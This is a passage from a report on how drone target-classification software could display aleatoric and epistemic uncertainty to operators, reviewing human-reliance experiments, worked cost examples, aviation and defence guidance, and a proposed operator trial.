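It also describes a robotics method by Park and colleagues (2024) that separates ambiguous requests from impossible ones. When the language model is very unsure about a request, the system checks whether the robot can carry it out. If it can, the robot asks the user to clarify. Otherwise, it declines. The drone might ask for clarification if told to "photograph the bridge" but decline to "photograph the inside of the tunnel".

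Research on longer tasks is at an early stage. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that most studies still use single questions and answers. It identifies four difficulties for agents: choosing an estimator, handling uncertainty about different kinds of things, tracking uncertainty as it changes during an interaction, and working without detailed benchmarks. It also includes a numerical analysis on the agent benchmark τ²-bench. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) has since contributed a taxonomy and an evaluation protocol.

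The drone shows why uncertainty that changes over time is difficult to display. Suppose the agent receives the order "photograph the bridge" and there are two bridges. At the first step its uncertainty is 0.693 nats. It picks the northern bridge without asking, and the next nine steps, from planning the route to taking the photograph, are routine. If each has zero uncertainty, the average over the ten steps is 0.07 nats and the latest reading is zero. The operator would see a confident agent even if it had gone to the wrong bridge. The software should therefore keep the first reading attached to the task until someone resolves the ambiguity.

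Errors in tool results can go unnoticed in a similar way. If a weather service returns yesterday's wind speed, the agent may base every simulated flight on it, and repeating the question will produce the same plan. The engineers have to test for this separately by feeding the agent outdated or false tool results and checking whether any of its uncertainty estimates rise.

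## What people do when the two kinds are shown to them

Since 2020, a few researchers have studied how people respond to the two kinds of uncertainty, mostly with online volunteers who estimated prices or costs. Military researchers have tested displays on tasks closer to the drone's, but those displays showed only one measure of uncertainty.

### Whether people see a difference

People may dislike epistemic uncertainty more than aleatoric uncertainty. In experiments going back to Daniel Ellsberg's work in 1961, people tend to prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, which psychologists call ambiguity aversion. Detection A, the vehicle in haze, is close to a bet with known odds if the classifier is calibrated for hazy images. Detection B, with the unusual paint, is closer to a bet with unknown odds, because its 60% is an average of conflicting predictions from different models.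 An ambiguity-averse operator would trust the label on B less, although both boxes show 60%.

Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, describe three ways people might respond to the two kinds of uncertainty. They might rely less on advice as either kind grows, without distinguishing the two. They might trust advice less when it carries one kind rather than the other, at every level of uncertainty. Or they might treat small amounts of both kinds alike but react more sharply to one as it grows. Holstein and colleagues trace this third pattern to Fox and Ulkumen's work on the psychology of the two kinds.

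Holstein and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Lace Padilla and colleagues as evidence that people can process several sources of uncertainty at once. The study combined pictures of a forecast's uncertainty with a statement of how confident the forecaster was. These two signals resemble a split display, since a forecast can show a wide spread of outcomes even when the forecaster knows the subject well.

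Clinicians seem to recognise the difference even when nobody names it. In *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a study of AI systems that prescribe medicines, clinicians read one scenario with aleatoric uncertainty and one with epistemic uncertainty. The scenarios did not use either term. Asked how they would review the two cases, 59.8% said that they needed fundamentally different approaches, 9.8% saw minor differences, 22.7% would treat both the same way, and 7.6% were unsure. The clinicians also chose what the system should show them when it passed the case to a human:

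| Preferred content | Aleatoric scenario | Epistemic scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of competing options | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| No recommendation (the AI abstains) | 15.3% | 46.9% |

Both shifts were statistically significant, but clinicians were divided on the epistemic case, and some wrote that they wanted both. These are stated preferences about written cases that made the cause of the uncertainty clear. A drone's display would have to convey the cause through estimates that may be wrong.

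### How researchers measure reliance

To see what people do with advice, researchers often ask for an estimate, show the advice, and let the person revise. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person then moves:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone values a house at $300,000. The AI gives a range of $340,000 to $460,000, and the researchers treat the midpoint, $400,000, as the advice. If the person revises to $360,000, the weight of advice is 60,000 / 100,000 = 0.6. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted the midpoint.

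Holstein and colleagues discarded every response with a weight below 0 or above 1.2, reasoning that they were probably random or outliers. This excludes anyone who distrusted the advice enough to move away from it. It can also exclude small, sensible revisions. Someone who starts at $395,000 and revises to $405,000 has a weight of 10,000 / 5,000 = 2, even though the final estimate is very close to the midpoint.

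### One kind of uncertainty at a time

In the first experiment, 80 US residents recruited online each estimated the prices of 12 houses from the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the living space and the median household income in the area. After making a first estimate, they saw a simulated AI's price range, which could be as narrow as ±3% or as wide as ±90%, and could revise their estimate.

Half of the participants learned that the range reflected "data uncertainty" (aleatoric), and the other half that it reflected "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic). A tutorial explained the term, and people could continue only if they answered every question about it correctly within two attempts. So the participants knew more about their kind of uncertainty than most users would.

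Participants relied less on the advice as the range widened (p < 0.001), but the label had no significant effect. Reliance fell more steeply under the epistemic label, though this difference was not significant either (p = 0.08). The weights below are calculated from the published coefficients, assuming ±50% was entered in the statistical model as 0.5.

| Width of range | Aleatoric, first estimate outside range | Epistemic, outside | Aleatoric, first estimate inside range | Epistemic, inside |
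|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| ±50% | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| ±90% | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

A gap of 0.15 at ±90% would matter if it were real, but the experiment had 40 people per group and the standard error is large. The data are compatible with anything from no difference to an epistemic slope about twice as steep as the aleatoric one. Holstein and colleagues call the trend non-significant in their results, yet in their conclusion they state as a finding that reliance fell more for epistemic uncertainty.

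The two right-hand columns are lower because people who find their own estimate inside the AI's range tend to keep it, and a wide range is more likely to include their estimate. If the midpoint is $400,000, a range of ±5% covers only $380,000 to $420,000, while ±60% covers $160,000 to $640,000, which includes almost any reasonable guess. A range that shows how little the AI knows can therefore feel like confirmation. The same could happen with the drone's range estimates, where an operator who guesses 600 m may feel supported by a display that reads 800 ± 400 m.

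In the simulation, the researchers moved each range's midpoint away from the true price by 0.75 times the stated uncertainty, whichever label the range carried. Participants therefore had reason to rely less on wide ranges, but not to treat the two labels differently.

### Both kinds on the same screen

The second experiment comes closer to the drone's split display. Another 80 people each estimated the prices of 16 apartments, and all of them saw the AI's overall range. One group saw only this range, while the other also saw each kind of uncertainty rated separately as very low, low, high or very high. Each person in the second group saw all 16 combinations of ratings once.

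Splitting the uncertainty hardly changed average reliance. The mean weight of advice was 0.475 with the combined display and 0.446 with the split one (p = 0.315). Within the split group, reliance fell as either rating rose. The table gives the change in the weight of advice relative to a "very low" rating, for people whose first estimate was outside the range.

| Rating | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|
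| Low | −0.134 | −0.033 |
| High | −0.217 | −0.179 |
| Very high | −0.267 | −0.244 |

The differences between the columns are not significant at any level. When both ratings were very low, the mean weight was 0.88. When both were very high, the mean was 0.18 and the median was 0, so at least half of the responses ignored the advice.

These declines may have little to do with the ratings, because a higher rating usually came with a wider range. Suppose the aleatoric and epistemic parts each contribute 10 percentage points to a range of ±20%. If the epistemic part rises to 40 points, its rating goes up, but the range also widens to ±50%. The statistical model included the ratings but not the width, so it can't separate their effects. The combined group saw similar ranges without any ratings and relied on the advice about as much as those who saw ratings.

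The best evidence that the ratings mattered comes from an exploratory comparison of how often people rejected the advice outright. The split group did so more often than the combined group when either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty was rated high or very high. After correction for multiple comparisons, the p-value was 0.026 for aleatoric uncertainty and 0.053 for epistemic uncertainty, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

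Holstein and colleagues suggest that showing people the sources of uncertainty explicitly made them evaluate the advice more critically. They paid a bonus to the best 10% of participants but did not analyse whether the final estimates were more accurate. Rejecting advice helps only if it is worse than the person's own guess. In this simulation, the AI's error grew with epistemic uncertainty, and the published procedure gives no such link for aleatoric uncertainty. If that description is complete, people had better grounds to reject advice with high epistemic uncertainty, yet the evidence of increased rejection is stronger for aleatoric uncertainty.

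The two parts also varied independently, which Holstein and colleagues acknowledge is not the case in many real systems. If the two estimates usually rise and fall together, as they did in the ImageNet benchmark, an operator will rarely see "very high" beside "very low", the combination for which a split display is most informative.

The ratings could also mislead because each one compares one kind of uncertainty only with other values of the same kind. In the simulation, the two kinds were of similar size on average. If epistemic uncertainty is usually much smaller, as it was in the tests on medical scans, a "very high" epistemic rating could describe a small part of the total.

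### A larger study with a different result

In a two-stage experiment reported in *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) had 240 people predict health insurance costs with the help of an AI. Participants relied on the AI less when it showed either kind of uncertainty than when it showed none, and aleatoric uncertainty reduced reliance more than epistemic uncertainty did. They were also slightly more satisfied with the system when it communicated either kind.

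*Layers of Uncertainty* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2025), an earlier report by the same researchers, has the same task and number of participants, so it probably describes the same experiment. It also reports that participants trusted a prediction shown with low uncertainty more than a prediction shown alone. A small stated uncertainty can therefore reassure people, though that reassurance would be misplaced for an object like the excavator.

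The larger sample may explain part of the disagreement, since a sample of 240 can detect a difference that a sample of 80 would miss. It can't explain why the trend in the first house-price experiment went in the opposite direction. The simplest explanation is that this trend was noise. In the second house-price experiment, the aleatoric ratings had slightly larger effects, which fits the insurance result, but the differences were again not significant.

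The task could matter too. Many people can roughly estimate what a house costs, but probably fewer can predict a stranger's insurance costs. A person with no good guess of her own may keep following an AI with limited knowledge, because its estimate is still better informed than hers. But if she hears that the costs are largely random, she may conclude that nobody can predict them well, including the AI. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by giving the same displays to people with and without experience of the task.

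Papers also explain the two kinds differently. Holstein and colleagues tell people about "data uncertainty", which someone could easily take to mean that the data are faulty. Asrzad and colleagues describe epistemic uncertainty as the result of limited or biased data, so they use the word "data" for both kinds. Small differences in wording might change which kind sounds more alarming.

Designers should want neither result. Random variation in prices affects a person's own estimate as much as the AI's, so aleatoric uncertainty alone is a poor reason for people to go back to their own guess. Epistemic uncertainty is a better reason, if the person has information the model lacks. If drone operators behaved like the insurance participants, they would discount the classifier most in haze, where their own view of the vehicle is no better than the camera's.

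The weight of advice also doesn't measure which check people would choose, the decision that matters most for the drone. Participants could move toward the advice or stay put, but they could not ask for another photograph of the house or call an estate agent. Two displays could produce the same average reliance even if one led people to choose a more useful check. The insignificant difference between 0.475 and 0.446 is therefore weak evidence against a split display. The clinicians did choose between different kinds of help, but only hypothetically.

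### Soldiers identifying targets in virtual reality

The closest military experiment concerns aided target recognition, in which software finds and labels possible targets for a soldier. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (2024), Gardony, Whitig and Okano recruited 36 active-duty US soldiers and analysed data from 29. In virtual reality, a soldier walked toward the participant from 50 or 75 metres away. The participant had to decide from the soldier's camouflage whether he was a friend or an enemy, while also watching nearby windows for a civilian.

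The researchers made some patterns harder to identify by mixing the friendly and enemy designs. In one condition, the display put only a box around the approaching soldier. In the other two, it also showed an estimate from 0 ("100% friendly") to 100 ("100% enemy"), as either a partly filled bar or a row of ten dots. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the soldier approached.

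Gardony and colleagues describe the estimate as a display of epistemic uncertainty, but it did not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. It behaved more like aleatoric uncertainty as defined for the drone, because a closer view reduced it.

The researchers expected the estimate to improve accuracy, and the dots to work best. They found little evidence that the estimate changed the overall error rate, but it did seem to change how soldiers handled distant targets with unmixed patterns. The table gives the estimated error rate for each answer.

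| Display | Wrong when the soldier answered "enemy" | Wrong when the soldier answered "friendly" |
|---|---|---|
| Box only | 18% | 38% |
| Box and bar | 39% | 39% |
| Box and dots | 33% | 37% |

With the box alone, the soldiers were cautious about calling someone an enemy, so they were wrong less often when they did. Gardony and colleagues attribute this caution to military training, which teaches soldiers to avoid firing on their own side. With the bar or the dots, the soldiers remained cautious about near targets but not distant ones. The researchers conclude that soldiers trust the software more when they can't see well.

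The same numbers suggest a less welcome interpretation. The estimate made answers of "enemy" less reliable without making answers of "friendly" noticeably more reliable. The soldiers also took 3.3 seconds on average to answer, so they often relied on the estimate early in the approach, before it had become more accurate. The evidence is thin, however. The plausible range for wrong "enemy" answers is 6 to 34% with the box alone and 20 to 47% with the dots, so the two overlap considerably. (For the bar, the published range is 1 to 22%, which doesn't contain the estimate of 39% and must be a misprint.)

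### Mistakes inside and outside the training categories

*Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, by Air Force researchers Harris, Capiola and colleagues, came closer to separating the causes, although the display did not separate them. In the study, 130 online participants monitored an image classifier trained on cats and dogs. Each of five rounds showed 15 images for 18 seconds, and the classifier mislabelled five. One group saw mistakes only on cats and dogs, while the other saw mistakes only on animals outside the training categories, such as squirrels.

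In both groups, a yellow border marked every mistake as low confidence. Participants could correct a label to "cat", "dog" or "other", and they lost part of their bonus for each image still labeled wrong at the end. They knew from the start that the classifier could not identify other animals.

The groups did not differ in how well they thought the classifier performed or in their stated willingness to rely on it. The group that saw mistakes on unfamiliar animals rated their understanding of how it worked higher (p = 0.039). They also responded to the mistakes faster but corrected fewer of them. Evidently, people do not always handle easily understood mistakes well, at least when they have little more than a second per image.

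This experiment gives only limited support for warning the operator about unfamiliar objects. The yellow border marked every mistake, whereas the drone's classifier gives the excavator a score of 97%. Participants also didn't need the display to know that the classifier was not equipped to identify the animal, because almost anyone can recognise a squirrel, but an operator looking at an unfamiliar military vehicle may not know when the classifier has this problem.

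### When more information about uncertainty helps

In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023), a study from the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Texas at Dallas, people made better decisions when they saw the uncertainty of an AI's predictions. The 445 participants, recruited online, read descriptions of individuals and judged, for example, whether a student would pass or fail. Some had no AI help, some saw an AI's prediction, and some saw the prediction with a picture of its uncertainty. Each person made 40 judgements and learned after each one whether it was correct.

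The prediction alone improved accuracy considerably, and the uncertainty display improved it slightly more (p = 0.049). People's confidence also matched their accuracy best with the uncertainty display. In a second experiment with 600 people, it made no meaningful difference whether the display showed a single value or a whole distribution, or whether it used a needle or dots.

The display showed a single combined measure of uncertainty. The researchers made 100 slightly altered copies of each description and recorded how much the AI's probability changed. They checked the measure against the correct answers before displaying it, which nobody can do for a new vehicle in flight. The result therefore shows the value of good uncertainty information, and a drone that displays a poor estimate may not provide the same benefit.

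In the first experiment, only seven of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty display were more accurate than the AI that advised them, compared with two of the 150 who saw the prediction alone. The researchers point out that the people and the AI had identical information. A drone's analyst has other knowledge, so she could contribute more than the participants did.

More detail can even discourage people from checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares ways of showing a language model's uncertainty, though it does not compare the two kinds. Marking uncertainty on individual tokens (words or word fragments) made people agree with the AI more often without helping them detect its errors. When uncertainty was attached to the relations in an answer, people clicked fewer links, searched the web less, and reported relying more on the AI. They seem to have substituted the uncertainty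 display for an outside check. A drone operator might similarly not ask for another pass if "ambiguous image" sounds like a complete explanation.

### When the system's reliability changes

The drone's reliability can change within minutes, for instance when it flies from open fields into a town with unfamiliar vehicles. Most studies of trust measure it only once, or use a system whose reliability stays constant. Marusich, Files and colleagues, another group that includes Army researchers, review this work in *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper with no experiment of its own.

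The review describes trust as slow to change and heavily dependent on how much people trusted the system a moment ago. People react more strongly to failures than to successes, and if the system's reliability stays constant, they adjust their trust less over time. An operator who has seen the drone label 200 vehicles correctly in open country may therefore keep trusting it for too long in the town. Cues that tell people when they are relying on a system too much or too little can help them adjust sooner.

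A good epistemic estimate could provide such a cue by rising as soon as the drone reaches the town. But the review suggests that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" may be too broad as display labels to help with a decision, and that more specific categories would be better, including corrupt, incomplete, inconsistent and imprecise information. A drone operator would learn more about what to do next from "image blurred" or "two sensors disagree" than from "aleatoric". No experiment in the review compares the two approaches, so this preference is untested.

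### From volunteers to trained operators

None of these experiments gave trained drone operators a display that separated the two kinds of uncertainty. The only soldiers tested saw a single estimate, and everyone who used a split display was estimating prices. Participants in the second house-price experiment took a median of 25.5 minutes, including the tutorials, and could reopen the explanations at any time. A drone operator may have only seconds and will probably have other things to watch.

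Training could make operators respond better or worse than the volunteers did. The soldiers' profession had made them cautious about calling someone an enemy, and the new display weakened that caution. Volunteers without that caution could not have revealed the problem, which is a reason to test a split display on the people who will use it.

Training may also help people read uncertainty. The position paper describes an experiment in which people chose when to leave for a bus from displays of its uncertain arrival time, and did better as they received feedback. In other work, people who had practised combining uncertain estimates of a location were later much faster than unpractised people, and just as accurate, at a related task that looked quite different. Tests on first-time users may therefore underestimate how well operators could use a split display after some weeks of practice. But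 the practice has to include feedback, and a drone operator often never finds out what the vehicle was. The designers would probably have to provide feedback in a simulator, using recorded flights whose vehicles they have already identified.

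## Deciding what the operator should see

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty helps the drone's operator only if she can do something besides accept or reject a label, and if that action suits one kind of uncertainty better than the other. Before building the display, a designer can estimate how much the separation would help, using the drawbacks of each action, its chance of success and how often the display would show the wrong cause of uncertainty.

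### What a correct split is worth

Suppose a wrong label carries a loss of 10 units and the classifier is 60% confident in its label for a vehicle. Accepting the label gives an average loss of 4, because it is wrong 40% of the time. A second look uses fuel and time equal to a loss of 1. It makes the label 90% reliable if the image was ambiguous, but leaves it at 60% if the vehicle is unfamiliar. Asking an analyst adds a loss of 2, and the analyst is right 85% of the time in both cases.

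| Action | Ambiguous image | Unfamiliar vehicle | Average for equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the label | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second look | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 3.5 |
| Analyst | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Best action for each | 2 | 3.5 | 2.75 |

An operator who sees only the 60% has to treat all these vehicles alike, so the lowest loss she can achieve is 3.5. If the display perfectly separated the two kinds of uncertainty, she could order a second look for the ambiguous images and call the analyst for the unfamiliar vehicles, which would reduce the loss to 2.75.

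Real splits take effort to read and are sometimes wrong. Suppose that reading one costs 0.3 and that a share e of the explanations names the wrong cause. An ambiguous image then goes to the analyst for 3.5 instead of 2, or an unfamiliar vehicle gets a second look for 5 instead of 3.5. Either mistake adds 1.5, so

average cost = 2.75 + 0.3 + 1.5e = 3.05 + 1.5e

The cost reaches 3.5 when e is 0.3. If more than 30% of the explanations are wrong, the operator does better without them.

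Engineers can compare this limit with their test results. If the epistemic readings for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold lies midway between them, 30% wrong explanations corresponds to an AUROC of about 77%. The invented result for the withheld rocket launcher, 81%, would give 27% wrong explanations, just within the limit. The new-camera result, 72%, passed its test but would give 34%, which is over the limit. The real error rates would probably be higher, because the display has to distinguish unfamiliar vehicles from ambiguous images, while the tests compared them with familiar vehicles in general.

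Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty helps most when the two are equally common, because when one is rare, a single rule already handles most cases well.

| Share of unfamiliar vehicles | Best single rule | Perfect split, before reading cost | Highest tolerable e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.30, second look | 2.15 | None, the split never pays |
| 30% | 2.90, second look | 2.45 | 0.10 |
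| 50% | 3.50, either check | 2.75 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 3.50, analyst | 3.05 | 0.10 |

The example assumes that labels with a 60% score are equally reliable for both groups. If labels on unfamiliar vehicles were right only 20% of the time, even after a second look, the total loss for each would be 9. With equal numbers in each group, a perfect split would still save 0.75, but each unfamiliar vehicle whose uncertainty the display wrongly attributed to the image would now add 5.5. The split would stop reducing losses at an e of about 0.13.

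The split is also useless if one action is best for both causes. If an analyst cost only 0.5, for instance, calling her would cost 2 in total for either kind of vehicle, and the operator could call her every time.

### Arguments for separate signals

Tomsett and colleagues argue for showing both kinds of uncertainty with military coalitions in mind. Coalitions may form quickly, so an analyst may have to use AI software from another country's forces without ever having trained with it. The software available to her can also change with her location and the state of the network. People usually learn where a system fails by watching it fail, but she may not have time for that. She has to decide quickly how far to trust each output, which Tomsett and colleagues call rapid trust calibration.

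They recommend that developers show users the level of both kinds of uncertainty along with an explanation of each output, because an explanation alone can mislead. In their example, a vehicle has a new camouflage pattern, so the network's internal representation of it may be meaningless, and so may any explanation based on that representation. If the display showed high epistemic uncertainty, the analyst would know not to trust the representation or the explanation.

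The argument is plausible, but it assumes the epistemic estimate works. It also applies less to a drone crew that has used the same classifier for months.

In *Uncertainty Quantification*, a 2023 article in a US Air Force journal, Reed calls for a military standard that would attach a measure of uncertainty to every piece of information in a digital system. Software could then include that uncertainty in later calculations. For drone video, the software would combine uncertainty about the sensor's calibration, possible tampering with the video stream, and the intelligence on where to point the camera.

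Commanders would set thresholds for action in advance. In Reed's example from space surveillance, software matches sensor data to a known object. Above 95% certainty, it adds the identification directly to a catalogue. Between 75 and 95%, it either looks for a match in intercepted signals or sends the case to a human.

Reed wants the calculation to include both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but the thresholds apply to a single figure. In the middle band, separate figures for the two kinds of uncertainty could show which of the two checks would help more, which the single figure does not. The upper band is more worrying because the same rule would let the drone's excavator, which scored 97%, enter the catalogue without a check. The proposal is therefore a good argument for recording uncertainty throughout a system, but not for acting on one threshold.

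### Arguments against them

A split that is wrong about the cause too often is harmful, and many methods produce two estimates that hardly differ. Operators may also ignore the distinction. Holstein and colleagues suggest that people's reliance may depend more on the overall amount of uncertainty than on its source. An operator who reads the split but sends every case to the analyst anyway incurs a loss of 3.8 instead of 3.5. If operators follow the split in only half of their decisions, the highest tolerable e falls from 0.3 to 0.1.

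Workload is harder to quantify. If a second look carries a penalty of 1 because it takes a minute, a reading penalty of 0.3 is equivalent to 18 seconds. A practised operator could probably read a two-word explanation in two seconds, a penalty of only 0.03. But two seconds for each of 200 vehicles adds up to almost seven minutes per flight, much of it spent on vehicles she would have accepted anyway.

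The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes a similar trade-off in its Concept Paper on machine learning. A detailed explanation may improve understanding, but it takes mental effort and can slow people down in a critical situation. A very short one may not help them understand enough. In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) found that few US military research programmes on AI directly studied trust between people and machines, and listed workload and uncertainty among the subjects for further work.

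These objections apply more strongly to explanations that appear on every detection than to a signal that appears only when the operator has reason to change what she does.

### Five displays for the same three vehicles

Suppose the drone runs the five-model ensemble and a separate distance detector, and the detector flags both the unusual paint and the excavator. The two-level display below uses only the ensemble's estimates.

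| Display | A, vehicle in haze | B, unusual paint | C, excavator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 60% | 60% | 97% |
| Number with a warning | 60% | 60%, "unfamiliar input" | 97%, "unfamiliar input" |
| Two levels | Ambiguity high, disagreement low | Ambiguity low, disagreement high | Both low |
| Summary, with detail on request | "Uncertain" (image unclear) | "Uncertain" (unfamiliar, models disagree) | "Uncertain" (unfamiliar, models agree) |
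| Recommended action with its reason | "Fly lower: image unclear" | "Ask analyst: unfamiliar input" | "Ask analyst: unfamiliar input" |

A single number is the right display if the operator cannot choose between checks, or if the estimates fail their tests. It takes the least time to read but hides the differences between the three vehicles.

**A number with a warning.** The warning already gives the operator what she needs in the cost example. She can call the analyst when the warning appears, and take a second look when the score is low and there is no warning. When the detector finds nothing, the space for the warning should stay blank instead of reading "familiar".

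Holstein and colleagues similarly suggest displaying only epistemic uncertainty in settings where cases unknown to the model carry high risks. In their example, a medical system encounters a rare disease, and the display prompts doctors to set the AI's advice aside and consult other experts. The suggestion draws on a non-significant trend in their first experiment.

False alarms could outweigh the benefit of the warnings. On the earlier example flight, the detector raised ten false alarms and three correct ones. Suppose all 13 vehicles have high scores, and the labels are wrong only for the three unfamiliar ones. If each error counts as a loss of 10 units and each consultation as a loss of 2, accepting every label gives a total loss of 30. Sending all 13 to an analyst who is right 85% of the time gives an expected loss of 45.5, so the operator would do better to ignore the warnings. The analyst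 may be more accurate on sharp images, but she has to be right at least 97% of the time for consulting her to be better. Consulting the 85% analyst would also be better if the loss from an error were at least 25 units, which is quite possible when the error is to report a civilian vehicle as military.

The designer also has to decide what to do with the percentage when the input is unfamiliar. An operator who sees "97%" beside "unfamiliar input" gets two conflicting messages, and the 97% is the less trustworthy one. Greying out the number, or replacing it with "label unreliable", would remove the conflict.

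The two-level display gives the most information about B but does not help with the excavator. The operator has to convert two ratings into one action, possibly within seconds. Holstein and colleagues consider both kinds of uncertainty useful for property prices, where the market's volatility matters to a buyer as well as the model's limits. Reed cites a warning from other researchers that people who seem to control settings they don't understand may get an illusion of clarity, or choose whichever setting gives the answer they want. That is a reason not to let operators adjust the two thresholds.

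Holstein and colleagues also propose a layered display, which first shows the general level of uncertainty and lets people open its sources. EASA's guidance has a similar objective, that users should be able to get an explanation or further detail on request. Reed expects operators to examine the sources of uncertainty when they have spare capacity, outside high-stress engagements. Layers save reading time on routine detections, but the operator needs the detail to choose between a second look and an analyst, so she would have to open it for almost every uncertain vehicle. Layers are more useful for background information, such as how many models disagreed.

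**Recommending an action with its reason** does the conversion for the operator, but the software then has to track changing costs. If low fuel raises the cost of a second look from 1 to 3, its total for an ambiguous image becomes 4, and asking the analyst, at 3.5, becomes the better choice. If a queue raises the analyst's cost from 2 to 3, her total becomes 4.5, so the software would recommend accepting a 60% label on an unfamiliar vehicle, at 4. That would be a bad recommendation if the 60% is too high, as it may well be for a vehicle the classifier has never seen.

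People may also accept a computer's output in place of their own judgement, a tendency Tomsett and colleagues describe as automation bias. Showing the reason for a recommendation gives the operator something to check. If the screen shows "Fly lower: image unclear" beside a sharp picture, she can see that something is wrong.

For the drone, the number with a warning is the best display to start with. If the detector works, it covers all three vehicles without stating the cause of every low score. The designer can add "image unclear" once the aleatoric estimate has passed its tests, and recommended actions once the software has reliable information about fuel and analysts.

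Wording may help too. Tomsett and colleagues cite evidence that people use words like "sure" and "confident" for uncertainty about knowledge, and "chance" and "probability" for randomness. The display could therefore show "60% chance military" for the vehicle in haze and "not sure: unlike training images" for the one in unusual paint. Tomsett and colleagues also cite research in which frequencies such as "6 in 10" reduced some errors in reasoning about probability.

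### Operators, mission planners and maintainers

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires project teams to identify the groups that interact with a system and work out how much each needs to understand. Explanations should then suit each group. Reed likewise recommends different displays for operators in wartime and for data scientists. The drone's software can compute the two uncertainty estimates once and use them in three ways.

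| User | Decision | Time available | What to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Accept, look again or ask an analyst | Seconds | A score, and a warning when it matters |
| Mission planner | Route, height, sensors and analyst support | Hours | Rates of warnings and low scores by area and weather |
| Maintainer | Repair, retrain or change a threshold | Days or weeks | Both raw estimates, with images and later findings |

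Planners need patterns more than individual readings. Suppose the detector flags 5% of vehicles in open country, which is its expected false-alarm rate, but 25% in one town. The planner can have an analyst available when the drone flies over that town. If low scores without warnings are common above a certain height in haze, she can plan a lower route.

Maintainers need the readings that the operator's screen leaves out. For each detection, the log should contain both estimates, the image, the software version, the threshold and anything an analyst later established about the vehicle. The images let maintainers find out whether a sudden rise in warnings comes from a dirty lens or a new type of truck. EASA recommends checking recorded data for model drift, in which the environment gradually becomes less like the training data.

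Reed would extend this record-keeping to equipment that contains no AI. A device that reads fault codes from an F-16 would attach an uncertainty to each reading, because another program might later combine readings from the whole fleet to forecast maintenance. Buyers of military equipment could use the same records to find the components that contribute most to the uncertainty. Reed acknowledges that uncertainty carried through a very complex system may grow until the final figure is useless, although the figures for individual components would still be informative.

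### What official guidance asks for

EASA's civil aviation guidance is a useful model for a military drone project, though it isn't binding on one. It treats a system's operating conditions and its confidence as two things to monitor. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers designed the system. For a camera, these can include ranges of brightness, contrast and blur. Under the guidance, training and instructions for users should include "procedures for handling possible outputs of the ODD monitoring and output confidence monitoring".

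The two monitors do not correspond exactly to epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. A sharp picture of an excavator could meet every limit on brightness and blur and still show an object the classifier has never learned. EASA addresses this elsewhere by asking developers to set requirements for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Users should also receive information about unsafe operating conditions so they can "take appropriate corrective action in a timely manner".

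Binding rules may follow the Concept Paper. EASA published a proposal on AI trustworthiness on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes it as a first step, with three months of public consultation and a second proposal planned for 2026. A civil designer should check the current wording before treating the Concept Paper's objectives as settled.

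The UK Ministry of Defence directive applies more directly to the drone because it lists software for detecting, recognising and identifying objects as an example of what it covers. Project teams must define and demonstrate an "appropriate response to reasonably expected inputs outside of the intended design", and the directive uses "must" for compulsory requirements. A civilian excavator near a road is surely a reasonably expected input, so the drone's designers would need to plan a response to it and show that the response works.

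These provisions call for monitoring, planned responses and timely information, but they do not require separate aleatoric and epistemic numbers. A score with a well-tested warning and a clear procedure could plausibly satisfy them, but a 97% on the excavator with neither would be hard to defend.

### A trial that could end the split

The trial should use trained drone operators and recorded flights with known vehicles. It should compare three displays: a number alone, the number with a warning, and the number with the same warning plus an "image unclear" explanation. The second display matters because the third, which separates the two kinds of uncertainty, has to improve on a simple warning and not only on a bare number.

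1. **Choose the vehicles.** Each operator judges 80: 40 clear and familiar, 16 blurred and familiar, 16 unfamiliar with low scores, and 8 unfamiliar with high scores.
2. **Keep the mistakes.** The displays use the drone's real estimates, including false alarms and missed vehicles. A perfect simulated warning would test a product that nobody can build.
3. **Make the checks cost something.** A second look uses simulated fuel and time, and the analyst replies after a realistic delay.
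4. **Train, then test.** Operators practise with feedback on every decision, and then work without it, as they would in flight.
5. **Add other work.** Operators answer radio calls during the test. Missed calls and a short questionnaire measure workload.

The engineers should record how often operators end up accepting correct labels (correct acceptance) and rejecting wrong ones (correct rejection). They need both, since an operator who rejected everything would score 100% on correct rejection. They should report correct rejection separately for unfamiliar vehicles with high scores, because good results on blurred images could otherwise hide a failure on excavators. They should also record which check the operator chose and how long each decision took.

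A small trial could easily miss a useful effect. Suppose operators choose the better check for 60% of low-score vehicles with one display, and the engineers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70% with another. At the usual 5% significance level, they need about 350 such decisions per display if the decisions are independent. But one operator's choices tend to resemble each other. With 32 low-score vehicles per operator and a correlation of 0.05 between any two decisions by the same operator, the requirement rises to about 900 decisions, or 29 operators, per display.

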